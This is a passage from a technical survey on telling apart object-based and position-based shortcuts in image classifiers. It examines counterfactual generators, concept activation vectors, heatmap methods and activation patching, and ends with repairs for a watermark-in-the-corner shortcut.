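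Hinns and Martens used both. In one experiment, they took photographs of rowing boats and had a generative model replace the water with grass. The label given by the classifier, a standard ResNet-50, changed for 68.8% of the segments named "river" and 71.5% of those named "sea". The grass filled the same area as the water, so these changes are evidence that the classifier responded to what filled that area and not merely to its position. In one image, however, the generative model also altered the faces of the people in the boat and wrote text across the grass, which makes the evidence less clean.

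In another experiment, they blurred segments of photographs of people climbing, which is closer to removal. The classifier, which had to recognise six activities, scored 99.43% on the training images, where the climbers were on natural rock, and 21.41% on test images with different surroundings, such as indoor climbing walls. Blurring rock caused 46.2% of the label changes in the climbing class, compared with 11.7% for trees. These changes reveal the shortcut without any of the test images, but they don't show whether the classifier would recognise rock in an unusual part of the picture, since the rock stayed where it was.

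The watermark experiment used horses and zebras from ImageNet. Hinns and Martens added a watermark to 10% of the horse photographs (5% of all training images) and trained a network that reached about 95% accuracy. They used one segmentation model to find watermarks and another to find ordinary objects. They then painted over the watermarks with a generative model and blurred the other segments.

Removing a watermark changed the label in 1.2% of images, the lowest rate of the seven segments listed, behind trees (5.3%), grass (4.6%) and fences (2.0%). But most of the photographs contain trees and grass, while few contain a watermark. When Hinns and Martens counted label changes per detection of each segment, the watermark came first, at 24.5%. The two figures are consistent, since the software detected watermarks in about 5% of the images, and 24.5% of 5% is 1.2%.

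An auditor sampling photographs at random would need to check about 80 to find one such label change, so the table saves a lot of work. The watermark's lead is less impressive than its first place suggests, because banners followed with 23.8% and rocks with 21.7%. The comparison is also uneven, since blurring a rock leaves more of it visible than painting over a watermark does.

The label stayed the same after three out of four removals because the network had also learned other signs of a horse, as it had to when nine out of ten horses in the training set had no watermark. Removing the watermark changes the label only where those other signs are weak. Recording the drop in score would also show the watermark's effect in photographs where the label stays the same.

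### The table of four corners

Hinns and Martens also suggest adding a position column to the table, to find out whether a model prefers a shortcut in certain places. They tried this in a run with watermarks in 25% of the images, spread evenly over the four corners:

| Position of the watermark | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Bottom left | 29.6% |
| Top left | 25.9% |
| Bottom right | 22.2% |
| Top right | 22.2% |

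They call the differences very small but say a slight skew to the left deserves further analysis. The percentages add up to 99.9%, so each one appears to be a corner's share of all label changes, not the proportion of watermarks in that corner whose removal changed the label.

The paper doesn't give the counts behind these figures. The smallest ones that fit are 8, 7, 6 and 6, a total of 27. If the corner made no difference, the expected count would be 6.75 for each, and the usual test of whether the deviations are larger than chance would produce gives

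$$\chi^2 = \frac{(8-6.75)^2 + (7-6.75)^2 + 2\,(6-6.75)^2}{6.75} \approx 0.41.$$

With three degrees of freedom, chance produces a value at least this large about 94% of the time. The true counts could be a multiple of these, which would increase $\chi^2$ in proportion, but the skew would become statistically significant only with more than about 500 label changes. So the table gives no good reason to believe that the network was biased toward the left.

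The experiment also could not show how well the table detects a position rule, because it included no model with such a rule. The watermarks were in all four corners, so the network had little reason to rely on any one corner. A better test would train a network on photographs with the watermark always in the lower left, then remove watermarks from test photographs that have them in every corner. An object rule would spread the label changes about equally across the four corners, while a position rule would confine them to the lower left.

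In this design, removing the watermark reveals something about position, because the test photographs contain it in different places. But if the label changes only when the watermark is removed from the lower left, the model could be using either a position rule or a mixed rule ("a watermark, but only in the lower left"). To tell the two apart, the auditor would still have to put a different object in that corner.

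### Generators that can move objects

In all of these edits, a person decides what to change. A generative model can search for the change instead, but only if it can move objects. *BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced an image generator that composes a scene from "blobs", which are ellipses with soft edges. Each blob has one set of numbers for its position and size and another for its appearance. The generator learned from photographs of rooms without object labels, and individual blobs came to represent beds, windows or lamps. Changing a blob's coordinates moved the object it represented.

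The generator could also produce bedrooms without a bed and a room with two ceiling fans, which are rare or absent in the training photographs. This helps with a crossed test, which depends on unusual combinations. However, each blob tends to stay in one region of the picture, and not every style suits every layout, so moving an object far may look less convincing than moving it a short distance.

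Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, use this generator to explain classifiers of driving scenes. Their method first finds the blobs that best reproduce a given photograph. It then adjusts them until the classifier changes its decision, while keeping them as close as possible to where they started. If $\phi_k$ contains the position, size, proportions and angle of blob $k$, $\psi_k$ describes its style, and $q$ marks the values for the original photograph, the method minimises

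$$L_{\text{decision}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\|\phi_k - \phi_k^q\|_1 + \|\psi_k - \psi_k^q\|_1\Big).$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives the desired answer. The sum is over the absolute changes to all $K$ blobs (40 in the driving scenes), and $\lambda$ sets how heavily these changes count. The user can restrict the search to the spatial numbers, to the style, or to the blobs of one car.

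These options come close to relocation and substitution. For the decisions "move forward" and "stop", Zemni and colleagues' full method changed the distance to the car in front. When they allowed only changes in style, the search altered the car's brake lights instead. For "turn left", the full method moved parked cars closer on the left, and a search restricted to the road added a double line. The correct rule for this task depends on both the object and its position, because a car on the left should prevent a left turn and a car on the right should not.

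An auditor has to read these explanations with care because the spatial numbers include a blob's size, so the search may enlarge a car where the auditor expected it to move. Fixing the size would isolate position, though in a driving scene a car that gets closer should also look larger. The search also favours the change with the smallest penalty. If new brake lights have a penalty of 3 and moving the car has a penalty of 5, the explanation will tend to show brake lights, even though moving the car would also have worked. Searching separately over position and style avoids this.

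The reconstruction of the photograph needs its own check. According to the supplement by Zemni and colleagues, the classifier made the same decision for the original and the reconstruction in 91.3% of cases. In the other 8.7%, reconstruction alone changed the decision. Comparing the edited image with the reconstruction instead of the original keeps this error out of the measured effect. In a preliminary trial with kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms, the method moved objects less than in driving scenes, and Zemni and colleagues take this as a sign that position matters less in these rooms.

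A later medical version restricts the search much more. Rossi, Lopez and Comminiello (2024), in *TACE*, found that OCTET tended to change the shape of the whole organ when they applied it to brain scans and mammograms. Their method finds the blob that changes most and then edits only that blob and those that overlap it. The results stay closer to the original image, but fewer of them change the classifier's decision:

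| Images | Method | Decisions changed | Perceptual distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | OCTET | 94.66% | 0.26 |
| Brain scans | TACE | 84.49% | 0.13 |
| Mammograms | OCTET | 99.33% | 0.33 |
| Mammograms | TACE | 82.65% | 0.20 |

Some of OCTET's extra successes may have come from distorting the organ, which would give a doctor little information about the tumour. The blobs in TACE still have separate codes for position and appearance, so the method could in principle move a tumour without changing its appearance. The measures in this comparison cover only whether the decision changed, how realistic the image looks and how close it is to the original, so they don't show whether the classifier's decision depends on where the tumour is.

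### Changing one named factor at a time

OCTET searches for a change to the image that alters the classifier's decision, then reports that change. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) instead sets a named property of the image to a new value and records how the classifier responds. The results include edits that don't change the label, which a search would discard.

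They tested the idea on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The set contains every combination of six properties, including the object's shape, its size and the floor's colour, so they could look up each edited image instead of generating it. For one picture the classifier had mislabelled, they tried every value of each property. Only changing the floor's colour corrected the mistake. The original hue was between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a hue between 0.6 and 0.9 would have given the right label.

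The experiment did not vary the object's place in the room, so it provides no evidence about position rules. If the image collection also varied the object's place, an auditor could run the whole crossed test by looking up images.

Parafita and Vitrià use a causal graph, a diagram of which properties influence which others. When they change one property, those that depend on it change as well. In one of their examples, changing an object's shape also increases its size. This is sensible for predicting what would happen in the world, but it can mix the effect of an object with the effect of its position. If photo agency A always puts its mark in the lower left and agency B in the upper right, changing the agency in such a graph would also move the mark. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of the object alone has to hold the position fixed.

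With patch swaps, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019, it is less clear what has changed. A small region of one photograph is replaced with a region from a photograph of another class, and a search selects regions that change the label. This is a form of substitution, since new content appears in a fixed place, but one patch can change several things at once. A patch with a zebra's head may also bring in different grass and light. Parafita and Vitrià object to such searches because some of the changes may merely accompany the one that affected the classifier.

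### Why small edits rarely move anything

Many recent methods generate counterfactuals with diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, FastDiME. It adds noise to a photograph and then removes it, at every step steering the image towards a chosen class while keeping it close to the original. It does the latter partly by penalising the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the two images. In the second half of the process, it also marks the pixels that have changed noticeably and resets the rest to the original.

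These constraints suit the purpose, which is to add or remove a feature such as a pacemaker without altering the rest of an X-ray. They also discourage moving anything, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a watermark has 1,000 pixels and each differs from the background by 0.5:

| Edit | Sum of pixel differences |
|---|---|
| Change the watermark's brightness by 0.2 | 200 |
| Remove the watermark | 500 |
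| Add a second copy elsewhere | 500 |
| Move the watermark to a place that doesn't overlap the old one | 1,000 |

Moving a watermark changes twice as many pixels as removing it, because pixels change in both places. Moving is also rarely necessary. Removing the watermark is enough if the label changes once the lower left is clear, and adding a copy is enough if the label changes once a watermark appears in the upper right. Either edit changes half as many pixels as moving. For a move to be the smallest of these edits that changes the label, the network must require both changes.

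OCTET instead measures the change in a blob's two coordinates when an object moves. For a given move, this change is the same whether the object covers 1,000 pixels or 10,000. Zemni and colleagues considered adding a penalty on pixel differences but decided against it because it would heavily penalize explanations that move objects. Parafita and Vitrià likewise warn that simple pixel distances include the large differences an intended change may cause.

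Weng and colleagues did not test how often their method moves objects, so this point is inferred from the method's design, and other settings could give different results. FastDiME can still be a useful test for shortcuts. Weng and colleagues trained three networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, using training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the condition had a pacemaker. When they removed or added pacemakers in a balanced set of test images, the networks' confidence changed by an average of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 respectively, ignoring the direction of the change. For the first network, removing a pacemaker lowered the confidence by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. For the third, the average changes were close to zero when direction was taken into account, because increases and decreases largely cancelled out.

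So the method distinguished a network that relied heavily on pacemakers from one that had no reason to. It did not show whether the first network recognised the device or reacted to anything bright in that part of the chest. To test this, an auditor could use FastDiME to remove a pacemaker and add one elsewhere, but would need to control where the new one appears.

The more recent *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* brings diffusion models closer to OCTET's approach. Its method, VOCCE, represents an image as a set of "slots" for objects or their parts and adjusts the slots to steer a diffusion model. The paper reports that VOCCE's edits are more local, stay closer to the original image and look better than those of earlier methods. Testing whether a model relies on an object's position would require a different measure, because moving an object a long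 way makes the edit less local and takes the image further from the original.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

Even an edit that separates object from position is of little use if the auditor misreads it. Zemni and colleagues tested this with a classifier that decided whether a car could turn right. They deliberately trained it so that cars on either side of the road could affect the decision, although only obstacles on the right should count. This position error is unusual because the classifier relied too little on position instead of too much.

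Forty volunteers who knew something about deep learning looked at 16 photographs with the classifier's decisions. Half of them also saw OCTET's counterfactuals. All then predicted the classifier's decisions for 12 new photographs, without explanations. Those who had seen counterfactuals were right 70% of the time, and the others 52.5%. The classifier was right on half of the photographs, so knowing the traffic rules didn't help.

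The participants also described in their own words how the classifier behaved. In the group with counterfactuals, 65% mentioned the left side, and nobody in the other group did. One participant guessed that the researchers had mirrored training images without changing their labels. Zemni and colleagues counted anyone who used the word "left". This measure is crude, but the difference between the groups is too large for that to explain it. The result is good evidence that people can discover a position error by looking at images in which objects move. However, 7 of the 20 people who saw the counterfactuals missed the flaw.

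A larger study by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, found a smaller benefit. The researchers created pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in how close one pair of legs is to the middle of the body. They also linked the animals' colour and block shape to the class, and the network used both to some extent. The background and the animals' posture had no link to the class.

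Each of the 240 participants saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The first group saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed as the network's score rose or fell. The second saw a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by score. The third saw concepts, recurring patterns from inside the network, with the matching regions highlighted in example pictures. After the researchers had excluded people who misunderstood the task, 192 remained, with these shares of correct answers:

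| Attribute | Relevant to the network | Counterfactuals | Sorted pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Guessing would have been right half the time. Counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, but their overall advantage over the sorted pictures was not statistically significant. People shown the concepts did worse than guessing, partly because the colour, the shape and the legs all occupy the same region, so people couldn't tell from the highlighted region which of them mattered.

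The errors about the background arose because the counterfactuals slightly changed its colour, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the position of the legs. Twenty-one people mentioned the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. A generator that moves a watermark and slightly alters the grass around it could mislead an auditor in the same way.

The counterfactuals also changed several relevant attributes together, and the size of a change was a poor guide to its effect on the network's predictions. The shape of the blocks changed more than the animal's colour (0.624 compared with 0.440), but when Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, changing the colour reversed 7.1% of predictions and changing the shape only 3.9%. If a generator changes an object and its position in the same image, people may likewise conclude that both matter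 when only one does.

One of the five attributes was a position, that of the legs relative to the animal's spine. It is measured within the animal, so it is part of what makes the animal a Peeky or a Stretchy and stays the same wherever the animal stands. The software that draws the pictures can also vary the animal's place in the image, but Sixt and colleagues did not ask participants about that.

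## Concept vectors and internal representations of what and where

The last section covered edits to an image and their effect on the classifier's output. An auditor with access to the network can also examine the layers between the image and the output. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called activations. Some directions in the space of activations correspond to things people can name, such as stripes, and researchers call these directions concept vectors. A concept vector seems to identify what the network has detected, which a heatmap does not, but it can also encode other information, such as the concept's position in the image.

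### Training a concept vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An auditor who wants a vector for "watermark" takes three steps:

1. Collect probe images: some photographs with a watermark and some random ones without. In one case, 30 photographs per concept were enough.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations of one layer.
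3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the watermarks.

The vector alone does not show whether the network uses watermarks to recognise horses. For that, Kim and colleagues measure how the class score changes when the activations move slightly in the vector's direction. If $a(x)$ stands for the layer's activations for image $x$ and $h_c$ for the score of class $c$ as a function of those activations, the sensitivity is

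$$D_c(x) = \nabla h_c\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive. A score of 0.9 for "watermark" and "horse" means that a small step towards "watermark" raises the horse score in 90% of horse photographs. The TCAV score does not measure how much the horse score rises, because it uses only the sign of the number for each image.

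Even two random sets of photographs produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In widely used networks, they confirmed that "striped" matters for zebras and "red" for fire engines.

In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a stack of feature maps. Kim and colleagues flatten this stack into one long list before training the classifier, so the concept vector has a separate weight for every feature map at every position. If the watermark is always in the lower left corner of the probe images, the classifier can put all its weight on that corner.

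### Vectors that contain a position

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) study this effect in *Explaining Explainability* and give two definitions. A layer's representation of a concept is spatially dependent if some function can recover the concept's location from the activations, for every image that contains the concept. A concept vector $v$ is spatially dependent for two locations $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ if

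$$a_{\mu_1} \cdot v > a_{\mu_2} \cdot v$$

for all activations $a_{\mu_1}$ of images with the concept at the first location and all activations $a_{\mu_2}$ of images with it at the second. Such a vector represents "stripes on the left", for instance, and not stripes in general.

A small example, constructed for this purpose, shows how the position gets in. Suppose a layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, one that responds to watermarks and one that responds to logos. A photograph with a watermark in the lower left gives

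$$\text{watermark map} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{logo map} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If every positive probe image looks like this and the negative ones give only zeros, the vector has a 1 in the lower left cell of the watermark map and zeros elsewhere. Its product with the activations is 1 for a watermark in the lower left and 0 for one in the upper right, so the vector is spatially dependent. If the probe images instead have watermarks in all four corners equally often, the vector has ½ in each cell of the watermark map, and the product is ½ regardless of where the watermark is.

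An auditor can use position-specific vectors on purpose. Suppose the horse score is the sum of the whole watermark map (an object rule), the sum of the lower left cells of both maps (a position rule), or the lower left cell of the watermark map alone (a mixed rule). Vectors trained for particular objects in particular places then give these sensitivities:

| Rule | "Watermark, lower left" | "Watermark, upper right" | "Logo, lower left" |
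|---|---|---|---|
| Object rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is the crossed test again, carried out on activations, and the auditor needs all three columns to tell the rules apart.

### Experiments on synthetic images and photographs

Nicolson and colleagues tested their vectors on Elements, a set of computer-generated images they designed for these tests. Each image is 256 pixels wide and contains four objects, which vary in colour, shape, texture and position. In one version, some classes depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". The paper's appendix describes the classes slightly differently, with triangles at the top or bottom and squares on the left or right. A network that does well on these classes has to use both appearance and position, so the researchers knew what a good test should find.

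To see where a vector puts its weight, they arrange it back into the shape of the feature maps and calculate its length at each place:

$$N_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_k v_{ijk}^2},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column and $k$ is the feature map. In the 2-by-2 example, the first vector has a length of 1 in the lower left cell and 0 in the others, and the second has ½ everywhere. The trained vectors behaved in the same way. When the red objects in the probe images could be anywhere, the average map was even. When they were only on the left, the weight was on the left. Single vectors trained on unrestricted images were still uneven, in a different pattern for each random set of negative images, and the map became even only when Nicolson and colleagues averaged many of them.

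They then trained 30 vectors for each concept and place and compared their TCAV scores with those of random vectors, using a significance threshold of $p < 0.01$. For "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high scores. The scores for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. The method therefore detected a dependence on position that the researchers had built in. However, the results appear only in charts, and because the classes depend on both object and position, the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle a rule based on position alone.

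They could not move objects in photographs from ImageNet, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges of the probe images. For a ResNet-50, they found examples, such as the class "anemone fish", in which at least one concept scored above the random level in one region and below it in the other. They also obtained position-dependent scores from a vision transformer fine-tuned on Elements, but these scores varied much less than those from a ResNet-50. They describe this result as preliminary.

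Unlike editing, concept vectors don't require probe images that show horses. An auditor could put watermarks in different corners of any photographs, train a vector for each corner, and apply the vectors to unaltered horse photographs. But the sensitivity describes the effect of a tiny step in the activations, while moving a real watermark changes them a great deal. A step in the vector's direction also may not correspond to any possible image.

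Results can also depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured how consistently a concept's TCAV scores had the same direction across layers, either raising or lowering the class score, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes, but 23% of the Elements values and 14% of the ImageNet values were 0.5 or lower. An auditor who tests only one layer could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

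### When the probe images repeat the pairing

Concept vectors have trouble separating cues that occur together, as do the networks they are supposed to explain. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red, so the vector for "red" also partly encoded "triangle". The TCAV score for "red" was therefore high for the class "striped triangles", although the class has nothing to do with colour. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on red.

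In a stricter version, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles, and the two vectors became almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. This is expected, because the probe images came from the same restricted set, so the positive images for both "red" and "triangle" showed red triangles. In the same way, if every watermark in the probe images is in the lower left corner, a vector for "watermark" and one for "something in the lower left" can coincide. The probe images therefore have to include examples of one concept without the other, even if the training images do not.

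Nicolson and colleagues' medical example shows how hard this is in practice. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions and made vectors for three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. The vector for dark borders had most of its weight at the top, so it probably represented dark borders there better than elsewhere. Retraining the vector on randomly flipped probe images improved its accuracy but made the weights only slightly more even.

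The ruler is the medical counterpart of the watermark, but TCAV gave no usable answer about its effect. The score in one layer suggested that a ruler made a diagnosis of melanoma more likely, while the score in a later layer suggested the opposite. The vectors separated pictures with and without a ruler about equally well in both layers, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either result.

### Removing position by pooling

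If an auditor wants to know only whether watermarks matter, position in the vector is a nuisance. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) remove it in *Probing the Probes* by requiring a feature map's weight to be the same at every place. If $\alpha_k$ is that weight, the product of the vector and the activations becomes

$$v \cdot a = \sum_k \alpha_k \sum_{i,j} a_{ijk},$$

so only the total of each feature map counts. The auditor can add up (pool) each map first and train the linear classifier on the totals. The researchers call the results translation-invariant vectors.

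In the 2-by-2 example, pooling turns the watermark map into a single number, which is 1 whether the watermark is in the lower left or the upper right. The pooled vector has ½ in each cell when written out in full. Its sensitivity is 2 for the object rule and ½ for both the position rule and the mixed rule. All three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 1 for every rule. The size of the sensitivity doesn't identify the rule either, because an object rule a quarter as strong would also give ½.

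Adding a pooled vector for "logo" helps only partly. Sensitivity to this vector is ½ for the position rule and zero for the other two, which shows that a network following the position rule also responds to logos. But a network that responded weakly to watermarks and logos anywhere in the picture would have the same two sensitivities. Pooled vectors can show that it doesn't matter which object is present, but they can't show that the object's position matters.

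Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector for 148 objects, such as cars and dogs, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used 50 photographs with each object and 50 without. They then tested the vectors on new photographs, both as they were and with the background replaced by that of a random image without the object:

| Training method | Original photographs | Background replaced |
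|---|---|---|
| Separate weight for each place | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Pooled, trained with outlines of the objects | 72.8% | 60.7% |

Pooling made the vectors slightly more accurate and less sensitive to mirroring the image, even though it left them with far fewer weights. The second column is more worrying, since guessing would be right half the time. Some of the drop may be because the edited photographs look artificial, but the vectors clearly contained a lot of information about the background.

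Another experiment confirms this. For each object, the researchers collected photographs without the object that the first linear classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second vector with these as its positive examples. Although none of its training photographs showed the object, the second vector recognised the object 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the normal vector. High accuracy therefore does not prove that a vector labelled "watermark" represents watermarks rather than, say, the kind of grass that often surrounds them.

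Pooling may not even remove position completely. Vectors for "building" often gave weight to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. The pooled vectors still did this, though much less. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect the cause is the padding at the image's edges, which lets convolutional networks encode position. In the 2-by-2 example, a third feature map that responded only to watermarks in the lower left would total 1 for those and 0 for all others, so a pooled vector could still use position.

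### Adding "what" to a heatmap

Another group of methods keeps the heatmap but divides it by concept. Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a version of LRP that sets to zero all relevance that doesn't pass through a chosen unit or feature map, then propagates the rest back to the pixels. This produces a separate heatmap for each feature map. To find out what a feature map represents, the auditor looks at the images in which it was most relevant.

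For the horse photograph, one heatmap might cover the watermark and come with examples of lettering, while another covers the ears. This gives more information than an ordinary heatmap, but the examples come from existing images. If every watermark in the collection is in the lower left, a feature map that responds to lettering anywhere will have the same examples as one that responds to it only in that corner. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to add images with watermarks in other places.

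CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, finds concepts without named probe images. It cuts many small crops from the photographs of a class, runs them through the network, and arranges their activations as the rows of a table $A$. It then approximates this table by a product of two smaller ones without negative numbers:

$$A \approx UW.$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept vector, and $U$ contains the amount of each concept in each crop. CRAFT estimates a concept's importance from how much the class score varies when these amounts change, and it can draw a heatmap for each concept. If a concept seems to mix several things, it repeats the analysis in an earlier layer.

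CRAFT's crops suggest a limitation like that of pooling. The network processes each crop enlarged and on its own, so a watermark cut from the lower left looks much the same as one from the upper right. The resulting concept is probably "watermark", regardless of how much its position in the original photograph matters. Like Concept Relevance Propagation, CRAFT can mark where a concept is in an image, but it doesn't move the concept.

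### What people learn from heatmaps

These methods address a common complaint that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network used but not what it detected there. For this complaint, Nicolson and colleagues cite Achtibat's paper and a 2022 paper by Colin and colleagues, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, which proposes evaluating explanations by how well they help people predict a model's behaviour.

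Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written at the bottom. For one network, the caption always named the object. For the others, they replaced some or all of the correct captions with random ones. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores closely matched the results.

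Fifty people recruited online then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks, made with two attribution methods, and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

This result is worse for heatmaps than the complaint implies. The captions were always at the bottom, so the picture and the caption differed in position as well as content. Readers only had to judge which area mattered more, yet they could not reliably get even this "where" information from the heatmaps. The study by Sixt and colleagues comes closer to the question of "what", because several attributes shared one highlighted region.

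Neither study moved an object to see whether people noticed that its position mattered. The driving study by Zemni and colleagues did depend on where cars were in the picture, but it tested counterfactuals, not heatmaps. Kim and colleagues also derived their caption vectors from images with the caption in its usual place, so the vectors do not show whether the networks would have used a caption at the top.

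### Tracing shape and position through a network

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so researchers can ask about an object's identity and its position separately. The model converts the image and the question into a sequence of units called tokens, each with its own activations, and produces the answer at the last token. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) traced identity and position information through such models in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*.

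Each image showed a coloured shape on a white background, at the top, bottom, left or right. In one set of image pairs, the shape changed but its colour and position stayed the same. In another, only the position changed. A third set had a second shape in the centre, and the question was where the first shape was relative to it.

Their main technique, causal patching, runs the model on both images of a pair with the same question. The researchers then copy the activations of some tokens from the second run into the first and check whether the answer changes to that of the second image. If $y'$ is the correct answer for the second image, they measure the effect by

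$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(y') - P_{\text{first}}(y')}{P_{\text{second}}(y') - P_{\text{first}}(y')},$$

which is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if the answer becomes as probable as it was for the second image.

There were two routes. In the direct route, the last token takes the visual information straight from the image tokens. In the other, the information first passes to the tokens of the question. To see which one a model used, the researchers patched the question's tokens in every layer and counted how often the answer followed them instead of the image. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with openly available parameters, the shares were:

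| Question | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Where is the object in the image? | 0.0% | 89.9% |
| Where is it in relation to another object? | 98.0% | 91.4% |

On the drawn shapes, where the pairs differed in only one respect, information about identity and position took the same direct route. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern, but in the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, position information also went through the question's tokens. The evidence therefore does not support the general claim that models use separate routes for "what" and "where".

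The photographs seem to show such a division, but their pairs were less strictly controlled. To test identity, the researchers compared photographs of different objects, and to test position, they mirrored the whole image, which moves everything in it. When the prompt listed the possible answers, information about identity also passed through the question's tokens.

Salazar and colleagues patched whole groups of tokens and leave finer components to later work, so the model could still represent shape and position by different numbers even though the two share a route. The shared route also doesn't show whether a shape's position affects the model's answer about what the shape is. They could test this by asking for the shape while patching in the image tokens of the same shape in another place. Like their other experiments, this would need image pairs that differ in only one respect and access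 to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to users of closed models.

### Present in a network but not used

One objection to looking inside a network is that it may contain information it does not use. For example, small extra layers can read position from ImageNet networks, which shows that the information is present but not that it affects the label. Likewise, a concept vector that separates watermarked photographs from others very accurately does not show that the watermark affects the label.

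Salazar and colleagues' results illustrate the objection. When Qwen3-VL-4B named a drawn shape, patching the question's tokens had no effect, even though these tokens contained the answer. When the researchers replaced the image with random noise and copied in the tokens' activations from the original run, the model named the shape correctly every time.

Removing part of a network can make that part seem unused even when the model normally relies on it. When the direct route was blocked, so that the last token could not read the image tokens, the model still named every shape correctly, apparently by switching to the other route. An auditor who relied on this test alone would conclude that the direct route plays no part, but blocking a route shows only whether the model can manage without it. Patching with a matched image, which tests whether the model normally relies on a route, had shown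 that it does use the direct one.

TCAV partly answers the objection, because it measures a concept's effect on a class score. Nicolson and colleagues' test for position requires both that the activations depend on where the concept is and that the class score respond differently to the activations at different places. A network could meet the first condition and still apply an object rule, because only the second tests how the network uses the information in its activations.

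Patching could provide a stronger check in an image classifier. The auditor would run the network on two photographs that differ only in which corner contains the watermark, and copy selected feature maps from one run to the other. (Copying a whole layer would usually just reproduce the second photograph's score.) Comparing the two photographs' scores already shows whether the watermark's position matters, without access to the network's internals. Patching would also identify which feature maps are responsible, which an engineer needs to know to correct the network from the inside.

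## How the distinction changes an audit and a repair

An engineer who finds that a horse classifier depends on the watermark in the lower left corner still has to fix it, and the right repair depends on the rule. A network that responds to watermarks and one that responds to anything bright in the corner make different mistakes:

| Photograph | Watermark rule | Corner rule |
|---|---|---|
| Horse without a watermark | zebra (wrong) | zebra (wrong) |
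| Horse, watermark in the upper right | horse | zebra (wrong) |
| Zebra, watermark in the upper right | horse (wrong) | zebra |
| Zebra, white stone in the lower left | zebra | horse (wrong) |

The watermark rule fails when a new collection of horse photographs has no watermarks, or when a photo agency prints the same mark on its zebra photographs. The corner rule also fails when the framing changes, for instance because new software crops the photographs differently.

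### Repairs that fit the rule

The usual treatment for a watermark rule is to remove the mark from the training photographs or to spread it over both classes. For a corner rule, it is to shift the photographs at random during training, so that a given corner no longer predicts the label. Suppose that every training horse has the mark in the lower left, no zebra has one, and nothing else bright appears in that corner. Some changes to the training photographs then leave a rule that still labels all of them correctly:

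| Change to the training photographs | Watermark rule | Corner rule | Mixed rule ("a watermark, but only in the lower left") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the horses' watermarks to random corners | Still works | Fails | Fails |
| Add a watermark to the upper right of every zebra photograph | Fails | Still works | Still works |
| Add a logo to the lower left of every zebra photograph | Still works | Fails | Still works |
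| Add a watermark to the lower left of every zebra photograph | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Paint over every watermark | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Moving the watermark can replace one shortcut with another, because it still predicts "horse" wherever it is. Shifting whole photographs has the same weakness, since the watermark moves with everything else. Shifting is most useful when many different things in the corner predict the label and the engineer can't list them all. If the watermark is the only cue, it is safer to paint over it or add it to the same corner of the zebra photographs.

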